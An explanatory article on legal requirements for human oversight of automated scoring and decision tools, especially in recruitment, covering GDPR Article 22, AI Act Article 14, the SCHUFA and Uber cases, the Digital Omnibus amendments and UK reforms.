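# Human oversight requirements in AI and data law, and what they demand of automated analysis tools

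## What do "human oversight" and "analysis tool" mean?

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person monitor an automated system, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Employers, banks, insurers and public authorities use software to score, rank, flag or classify people, and lawmakers increasingly require that a person keep some control over the resulting decisions. The two main laws in Europe are the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. The GDPR governs the use of personal data, with or without AI. The AI Act governs AI systems and, among the uses it permits, places the strictest requirements on those it lists as "high-risk", which include recruitment.

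An automated analysis tool is software, with or without AI, that turns data into a score, ranking, flag, classification or summary for use in decisions. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, which INNOQ's *Definitions* reproduces, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A formula that adds two points for each year of experience and five for a degree infers little or nothing, so it may well fall outside the AI Act, but it still processes personal data automatically and can keep someone from getting a job. A language model that shortens a CV to three lines is also an analysis tool, even though it produces no score, because a recruiter who reads only those lines decides on facts that the software selected.

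### Ten thousand applications

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for a job. A tool it bought from a software company scores each application from 0 to 100 for predicted suitability and recommends rejecting the 7,000 applicants who score below a cut-off.

People can act at several points here. Before the run, someone chooses the past hiring data the tool learns from, the criteria it uses, and the cut-off. Moving the cut-off a few points may change the outcome for hundreds of people. During the run, a recruiter can open every proposed rejection and approve or refuse it, or a supervisor can monitor overall results, such as rejection rates by age or sex, and halt the run if something looks wrong. After the letters have gone out, staff can review the cases of applicants who complain. These options take very different amounts of staff time. At three minutes a case, reading 7,000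 proposed rejections takes one recruiter 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks.

Data protection law calls the employer in this example the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the applicants' data. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) summarises the AI Act's two main roles. A provider builds or commissions a system and then markets it or brings it into use, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own tool and brings it into use under its own name is both. Roles in data protection law can also change. If the software company decided to reuse the applications to train its next product, it would be setting its own purpose and would be a controller for that reuse.

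Scoring an applicant is profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Recital 71 of the GDPR, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, lists performance at work first among the things that profiling may predict (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Profiling is distinct from making a decision. The tool has profiled all 10,000 applicants once it has scored them, even if a recruiter then reads every file and ignores the scores.

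But the numbers are hard to ignore. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes it, in a phrase from earlier research, as using the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". A recruiter who sees a 31 beside an applicant's name may skim the CV for whatever explains that number. The same paper notes that people also make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs because they distrust the machine or are too confident in themselves.

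### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the writing on oversight is about whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop", and authors use the phrases loosely. Some computer scientists use "human in the loop" to mean a person who labels training examples for a learning system, while others mean a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that the label covers everything from trivial monitoring to involved interaction.

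Baum and Laux instead propose a causal test, based on whether the process would still produce a decision if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and their contribution works as a gate because every decision requires it. If the process reaches a decision by default, but a person outside it can prevent, change or override the result, that person is on the loop and works as a switch.

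In the recruitment example, the difference can depend on one software setting. If each rejection letter waits until a recruiter clicks "approve", the recruiter is in the loop, however little thought goes into the click. If the letters go out after 48 hours unless a recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's influential 2000 scale of automation levels puts these arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority. Baum and Laux object that the person's role has changed in kind. If the recruiter falls ill, every letter is held up under the first arrangement, whereas under the second the letters still go out and nobody notices the absence.

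The label also depends on which decision is meant. Suppose the 3,000 applicants above the cut-off go to a recruiter who picks whom to interview, while the 7,000 rejections go out automatically as a supervisor watches. It is then true that a human decides whom to interview, but the 7,000 were still rejected without a human deciding their cases.

Timing also matters, at least for the person on the loop. A supervisor who can stop letters before they are sent can still change an applicant's outcome, even by checking only once a week, provided the letters wait until then. Someone who reads the logs a month later can only improve the next round. Choosing the cut-off in advance is another kind of control, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. They count it as on-the-loop involvement only if the person can inspect how the tool behaves in use and revise the choice; otherwise it is ordinary design.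 Complaints fit this scheme awkwardly, because a reviewer who reverses a rejection changes that decision after it has taken effect. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło published by In Principle, nevertheless treats the review of contested results as a form of on-the-loop oversight, suitable only for outcomes that can still be undone.

### Where the rules came from

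The idea that a machine should not decide alone about a person entered European law in France, well before such machines were common. In the 1970s, a press report revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. The prime minister barred departments from linking more files without his permission and had a commission set up to propose safeguards, according to the commission's report, the *Rapport Tricot* (1975). France passed a data protection law in 1978.

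Article 2 of that law, in the final text given in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions may use such a profile, but not as their *sole* basis. A French employer could therefore consult a computed personality profile but could not reject an applicant on that alone. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

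Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces how the French rule spread. Neither the early German data protection laws nor the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention contained a similar rule. The European Commission's 1990 draft for a data protection directive then repeated the French formula almost word for word. The final version, Article 15 of the 1995 directive, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of them such as their performance at work or creditworthiness. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, which is why Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls it a qualified right.

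Article 22 of the GDPR succeeded Article 15 and keeps the word "solely". Djeffal reports that during the negotiations the European Parliament proposed covering profiling that led to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final text left out "or predominantly". Those words would have mattered a good deal for recruitment, because they could have covered recruiters who look at the files but follow the score nearly every time.

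The AI Act instead draws on ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the Commission, published in April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The Act's preamble cites the guidelines by name. "Human agency and oversight" is one of their seven requirements, and ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* says it can be met through a human in the loop, on the loop, or "in command". A human in command decides whether and when to use the system at all, and watches its overall effects. Wojdyło, in *In Principle*, gives the example of a tool that decides on pay rises, where the person in command checks that the results as a whole respect some standard of parity but never looks at an individual rise.

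### Two articles, two positions

Because of these separate histories, two EU provisions seem to give the human different roles. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the natural way to avoid the restriction is to involve a person in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. Baum and Laux conclude that Article 22 points to a human in the loop and Article 14 to a human on the loop, and that Article 14 may protect people better. They argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a human was present, and that even a recruiter who approves 7,000 rejections without reading them meets that description. Under Article 14, the human must be prepared and able to step in.

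The contrast is useful but probably too simple. Many lawyers read Article 22 less literally. Djeffal lists commentators who consider a decision automated even with a person involved, if that person lacks competence or actual influence over the result. Article 14 also sometimes requires approval in advance. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Wojdyło goes further in In Principle and argues that wherever an output is irreversible, a person must be able to examine each case before the output takes effect. His example is software that removes students from an exam for suspected cheating. A job rejection is reversible until the employer fills the post.

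Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop, because they argue that somebody who has to act for the process to run is part of it and poorly placed to supervise it. The expert group used the term for all three positions, and this wider use is more common. Baum and Laux accept that one person may both act in the process and supervise it. For example, the recruiter who must approve each rejection is often also the only person likely to notice that the tool has begun to mark down everyone with a career break. Baum and Laux regard this as a conflict of roles that the employer should design the process to avoid, perhaps by having somebody else review the overall pattern of rejections.

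### Preventing errors, and keeping someone answerable

The difference over position reflects a difference over purpose. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues also treat reducing risk as the main objective, and mention accountability and responsibility among other possible objectives. The French legislators of the 1970s were more concerned with responsibility. They conceded that human decisions are fallible, but feared, in Djeffal's translation, a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". By 1992 the Commission had combined the worry about mistakes with the worry about who answers for them. In a passage that Djeffal quotes, it warned that a decision-maker might attach too much weight to a result with an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate his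 own responsibilities.

An employer that cared only about mistakes would assign its reviewers to the files where they improve the most outcomes. If tests showed that the tool's errors cluster within five points of the cut-off, recruiters would read those files and leave the rest to the software. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar statistical method, in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, that answer is used without human review. If it contains several, a human picks among them. On certain tasks, restricting the human's choice this way made the joint decisions more accurate. In recruitment, however, an applicant with a score of 12 would be rejected without any human considering the decision.

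If the aim is to make someone accountable for each rejection, a named recruiter must also review each rejected applicant's file and be able to explain the outcome. This takes most of the 350 hours, and it could make the results worse if recruiters overrule the tool when it is right.

Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict between the aims, and they have a point about any one overseer, because the power to intervene, sufficient knowledge and self-control make a person both effective at reducing risk and morally responsible. But their argument is about the qualities an overseer needs, and the employer must also decide how many files an overseer opens. A supervisor who watches the whole run may prevent hundreds of wrongful rejections and still be unable to tell any applicant why she did not get an interview.

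## When does a tool's output count as an automated decision?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a job applicant who did not get an interview has a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, reads this as a prohibition, though the wording suggests a right that she has to claim. An employer can therefore break it before any applicant complains.

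### What Article 22 covers

The prohibition applies only to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

In recruitment, the requirement for a legal or similarly significant effect is easy to meet. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract or refusing a state benefit. Missing out on an interview does not change an applicant's legal position, but recital 71 of the GDPR lists online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a similarly significant decision, along with the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

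Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what people do with each case. If nobody opens the files before the 7,000 rejection letters go out, the rejections are solely automated. That is probably still true if a supervisor watches overall rejection rates, because she has not considered any individual applicant. If a recruiter approves each letter, the answer depends on whether the review is genuine. Regulators have set out this test in guidance, and the UK has written it into its own version of the law.

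The GDPR does not define "decision". In the example, the obvious candidate is the rejection, with the score as only a step towards it. A German credit agency argued unsuccessfully for this reading, under which a company that calculates scores and leaves the rejecting to others never takes a decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. She challenged that decision in the administrative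 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the scoring itself fell under Article 22.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The Court considered the word "decision" broad enough to include the calculation of a probability, and no human took part in that calculation. To conclude that the score significantly affected the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases.

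The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would then have no duties under Article 22 and would not have to explain its scoring as an automated decision. The bank could not explain the scoring either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, so the woman would have nobody to ask for an explanation.

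The ruling weakens the literal reading of Article 22 that Baum and Laux criticise. Even if a recruiter approves every rejection, a court can now look for the decision in the earlier calculation of the score, which involved no recruiter. The recruiter's review makes a difference only if the score has not already largely determined the outcome.

The Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. If recruiters keep 20 of the 7,000 applicants whom the tool proposes to reject, they follow it in 99.7% of those cases, which looks a lot like what the banks did. But a high rate of agreement only suggests reliance and doesn't prove it. Recruiters who read every CV before seeing the score might also agree with a good tool nearly every time, without having drawn on it at all. Whether the output counts as an automated decision can also differ above and below the cut-off. An employer may choose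 freely whom to interview among the 3,000 applicants above it and still rely on the score almost completely for everyone below.

### What this means for a vendor whose tool "only informs"

The software company's contract might state that its tool only supports decisions. SCHUFA made a similar argument, but the Court's test depends on how customers use the score in practice, and such a clause only describes the intended use.

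Responsibility for the score depends on each organisation's role under data protection law. If the vendor scores applications on the employer's instructions and for no purpose of its own, it is a processor, an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The employer, as controller, is then responsible under Article 22. The ruling still affects the employer, which can no longer treat the score as harmless preparation for a decision its staff make later.

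A vendor that builds its own database of candidates, scores them by its own method and sells the scores to many employers is much more like SCHUFA. It is a controller, and producing the score may itself count as an automated decision by the vendor. The ruling concerns credit agencies, so a court would have to extend it to job scores. The extension seems small, since the Court's test refers to contracts in general, which include employment contracts.

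Whether a vendor's score counts as an automated decision depends on what its customers do with it. One employer may treat a score of 31 as a reason to read the application more carefully, while another rejects everyone below 50. The vendor has sold both employers the same score, but it has probably taken an automated decision only in the second case. A vendor that wants to argue that its tool only informs decisions would therefore need to find out what happens to low-scoring applicants at each customer, for instance how many of them get an interview.

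The ruling's implications are less clear for a tool that only summarises CVs, because a summary may not point to any particular outcome. The Court considered a probability, and a low one indicated what the bank should do. A summary that ends with "does not meet the requirements" is probably close enough to a score to count, while one that only lists previous jobs probably is not.

### Exceptions and safeguards

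Article 22 permits solely automated decisions with significant effects only when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because it must be freely given, and an applicant who thinks she won't get the job if she refuses has little freedom to refuse. An employer might be able to rely on consent if it offered a real alternative, such as having a recruiter read the application. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, the Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German provision on scoring met that standard.

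The remaining exception, for contracts, depends on the meaning of "necessary". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, discussed a case very similar to the example of the 10,000 applications in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). A popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot in practice find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically. The Working Party accepted that automated decisions may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist, but not if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. The employer with 10,000 applications therefore has only an arguable case, since five recruiters could read all 7,000 files in less than two weeks.

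If the employer relies on the contract exception or on consent, it must give applicants at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Because this intervention comes after the decision, the decision still counts as automated. It also takes much less time than reviewing every rejection in advance, because nobody reads the files of applicants who don't ask for it. If one in twenty of the 7,000 rejected applicants asked, the employer would have 350 cases to review. At three minutes each, they would take 17.5 hours, compared with 350 hours for all 7,000. Contested cases probably take longer, but even at 15 minutes each they would take about 88 hours.

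Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. In addition to one of the three situations, the employer then needs either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards in either case. These limits can apply to a recruitment tool even if it asks no sensitive questions, because a CV may mention a post in a trade union or volunteer work for a church. In 2022, the Court held in case C-184/20 that data which reveal sensitive facts only indirectly are also covered. An employer that relies on the contract exception therefore has to know whether its tool gives weight to such entries.

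Other articles of the GDPR require the employer to tell applicants that it makes automated decisions, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. The Court explained the second duty in a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet.

### The Uber fine

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French authority, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Uber's system blocked a driver's account temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers rated the driver too low, and permanently if the low ratings persisted. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. It considered their effects significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides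 or earn money through the platform.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The Board, which brings together the national authorities, reports that Uber violated the prohibition in Article 22 and breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber has stopped both violations. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

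It was the third fine to follow from the drivers' complaint. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority had fined Uber EUR 10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and EUR 290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. The three fines total more than EUR 1.1 billion.

If the fine survives the appeal, it will matter to employers mainly because it implies that a temporary measure can count as a decision. When Uber blocked a driver's account, the authority treated the block as a decision with significant effects, even though Uber could restore the account, because the driver lost income in the meantime. An employer that automatically puts low-scoring applications on hold and fills the job before anyone looks at them would struggle to argue that it had not yet decided on them.

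The case offers much less guidance on the word "solely". According to the authority, nobody at Uber was involved in these decisions, so it did not have to assess a superficial human review. In recruitment, superficial review is more common than no review, and it is harder for a regulator to prove.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, while the Uber case was still open, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify several EU data laws. The proposal would change when solely automated decisions are allowed but not what counts as one, so the SCHUFA ruling would remain relevant.

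The Commission proposed two changes to the article. It would state that such decisions are permitted under certain conditions, rather than give people a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from the member states' negotiations, reproduces the proposal in order to amend it and includes the Commission's explanation that the aim is greater legal certainty. Under the proposal, an employer choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but would not have to compare them with a human reader.

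There is a reasonable case for the second change. With enough staff, people could make almost any decision that a computer makes about a contract, so if "necessary" means that no human could do the job, the exception covers hardly any decisions. Companies that now rely on it cannot be sure how much extra cost or delay makes automation necessary, and a wrong guess exposes them to fines like Uber's.

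In *Beyond Simplification*, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects to both changes. It argues that the necessity test is deliberately strict and requires automation to be indispensable to the contract, not just efficient or cheap. If the existence of a human alternative no longer counts, a company can design its service around automation and then call the automation necessary because the service depends on it. EDRi names recruitment among the areas where this matters most, since employers can plausibly claim to operate at too large a scale for human review even when it remains feasible.

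EDRi probably overstates how strict the present rule is, given that the Working Party accepted automatic shortlisting for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. For very large employers, the Commission's wording would mostly confirm what the authorities' guidelines already allow. It would change more for small employers. Someone could read 200 applications in ten hours, at three minutes each, so an employer that received that many would find it very hard today to argue that automatic rejection is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the option of having a person read them would no longer count against the employer.

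The effect of changing Article 22 from "not allowed unless" to "allowed only if" is harder to predict. The two wordings permit exactly the same decisions, but EDRi fears that people would read the conditions differently, so that automated decisions would become the normal case and the affected person would have to show why they should not apply to her. The concern is fair, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court relied on the protective purpose of Article 22 in SCHUFA. But it is a prediction about future judgments, and the employer would still have to show that one of the three conditions was met.

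### How the Council changed the proposal

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and the removal of several other amendments.

By April the change was back in a different form. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to the second draft, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with the same three limited exceptions. The Commission's point about necessity moved to recital 38, in the preamble. Under that recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automated processing is not the only way to take it. The draft negotiating mandate of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the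 European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this clarification.

So the Council rejected one of the Commission's two changes and kept a weaker version of the other. How much weaker depends on the legal force of recitals, which can influence how courts interpret a law but do not bind as its articles do. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which argued for a more ambitious reform of the GDPR, complained that much of what remained of the Commission's ideas had moved into recitals and guidance. An employer with 200 applications could cite recital 38 in its defence, but a court could answer that the article still requires the decision to be "necessary", and that a ten-hour task does not make it necessary.

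Another part of the package may affect rejected applicants just as much. The woman in the SCHUFA case learned her score by using her right of access, which lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant who requests her score to help prove discrimination might well face that objection. The Council's drafts instead focus on abusive intent, which the employer would have to demonstrate.

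### Where the amendment stands in December 2026

The member states agreed on their common position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Germany's known objections are about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not automated decisions. White's summary of the position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), does not mention Article 22 either. The article has become a minor issue in these negotiations compared with the definition of personal data or the training of AI models.

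Talks between the Council and Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that campaigns against weakening the GDPR. In October, Rudl wrote that Parliament expected to be ready in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in early December in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that work in Parliament had paused over a split within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. The EU's heads of government had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, and this one will miss that deadline.

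News about "the Digital Omnibus" can be confusing because the Commission's package also contained a separate proposal to amend the AI Act. The AI Act proposal moved much faster. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it became law the same year. It did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, which still applies in its original wording.

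## When is human involvement meaningful?

In data protection law, human involvement in a decision is meaningful if someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome considers the relevant information, has time to do so, and acts before the decision takes effect. Otherwise the decision is "solely" automated, and the special rules for such decisions apply. Regulators and courts developed this test from the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't spell the test out.

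### The European authorities' guidelines

The test comes from guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added.

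A recruiter who reviews 7,000 proposed rejections could fall short on any of these points. She may lack real authority if she needs a manager's signature to keep an applicant but not to reject one. She may lack competence if she can't tell whether a score of 31 means a poor match or a CV whose layout the tool couldn't read. If her screen shows only the score, she lacks the information she needs to disagree with it.

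The Dutch data protection authority goes further. Its July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. If a hiring tool scored only the CV and the recruiter reads nothing else, she can catch a misreading but will miss a cover letter that explains a two-year gap in employment. The guidance covers human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, so an employer can't meet it just by picking a good reviewer.

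Reviewers need enough time to assess each file thoroughly. At 20 seconds a file, one recruiter could get through all 7,000 in about 39 hours, but she could not properly read a CV and a set of interview answers at that speed.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Courts have rarely had to apply this test. The consultation draft of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a comment that precedents are "scarce". The most detailed precedents come from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. According to the trade publication TaxiPoint, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts, while six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers sought access to their data.

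Uber had a human review process for driver deactivations. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, fraud-detection software first flagged drivers by applying dozens of rules. Uber told the court that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. As Uber described it, this process comes close to meeting the guidelines.

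The court nevertheless found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). A member of the chambers had advised the drivers' lawyer. The lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviews.

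The court reached a different conclusion about the remaining driver. Uber had interviewed that driver before deactivating the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The drivers' cases differed mainly in the evidence. Uber's protocols described what its staff were supposed to do, whereas the interview showed that someone had engaged with at least one driver's case. An employer would therefore be in a weak position if its only evidence were a written policy that recruiters read every file, with no records such as notes on individual applicants or cases in which a recruiter disagreed with the tool. The ruling probably doesn't oblige employers to interview everyone they reject, and an interview isn't conclusive, since the interviewer may have already decided.

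The Ola case covered scores as well as final decisions. Ola assigned its drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and the court ordered it to disclose information about both. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but the court found a complete refusal disproportionate.

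### The UK's new rules

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law, known as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. A suitability score is profiling, so the more closely rejections follow the scores, the harder it is for an employer to argue that its recruiters were meaningfully involved. The SCHUFA ruling dealt with a similar problem, lenders that draw strongly on a score. It doesn't bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU. Under Article 22A, reliance on profiling is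 also only one factor.

The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A recruiter who clicks "approve" 7,000 times without reading anything would pass this test because she could have rejected each decision, but she would almost certainly fail the test for employers.

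The larger change is in what happens once a decision counts as solely automated. The law firm blog Inside Privacy quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK employer no longer has to fit automatic rejection into one of the three exceptions in the EU's Article 22. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, though it can't use "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of pre-approved public-interest purposes. Under the UK's Article 22C, it must also give applicants information about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer with only 200 applications would struggle to justify automatic rejection under the EU's rules but can probably use it in the UK.

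Article 22B still prohibits automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data, with two exceptions. An employer can make such a decision if it is based entirely on data that the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be reasons of substantial public interest. Few employers could show a substantial public interest in sifting CVs automatically. If the tool gives weight to an applicant's post in a trade union, an employer without valid consent will usually have to remove that information or meaningfully involve a recruiter in the decision.

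Ministers also have considerable room to change the test. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to decide whether quick approvals of low scores count.

Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, an opinion article published while the reform was still a bill, argues that the reform weakens protection without offering another guarantee of fairness. But the article doesn't support restoring the old Article 22 either. It argues that the degree of human involvement should depend on how much a decision calls for empathy or judgement, and that a yes-or-no rule is increasingly unsuitable. The new law still has a yes-or-no rule, so a slight difference in how involved an employer's reviewers are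 can determine whether the employer has all of the duties under Article 22C or none.

### The Information Commissioner's draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and no final version appears to have followed by early December, so for now employers have the regulator's provisional reading of the law. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO will withdraw its previous guidance only once the new text is final, and the new text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

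The relevant chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

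The list closely follows the European guidelines, but the ICO adds that reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If a recruiter reads one in 20 of 7,000 proposed rejections, the other 6,650 applicants still receive solely automated decisions, even if the sample shows that the tool works well. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. Uber lacked such a record in the Amsterdam case.

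Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens long before anyone applies. But the ICO accepts that a person can decide in advance by setting a simple rule. When a shop programs its terminal to refuse certain payment cards, the shop has made the decision and the machine only carries it out. The same is probably true of an employer that automatically rejects applicants who lack a legally required nursing registration. A cut-off of 50 on a suitability score is different, because the tool has to evaluate each applicant before the cut-off can be used. The ICO treats a similar evaluation, of prospective tenants on a lettings platform, as a decision by the system.

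In one of the draft's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits from a profile of each customer's spending, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result, which does not count as meaningful involvement. The draft does accept an example in which a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO does not mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late. She might have looked only at the timestamps that triggered the flag, which would be hard to reconcile with the Dutch requirement to look beyond the algorithm's inputs. The example is easier to accept if nobody disputes the lateness and the manager is deciding only whether it deserves a warning.

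### What the Commissioner found in recruitment

On the same day as the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of automated recruitment. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions".

Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO study's chapter on this question, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

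In a case study in the chapter, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated. The manager had the information and apparently the authority, and she clicked the button to reject them, but she didn't use the information for those candidates.

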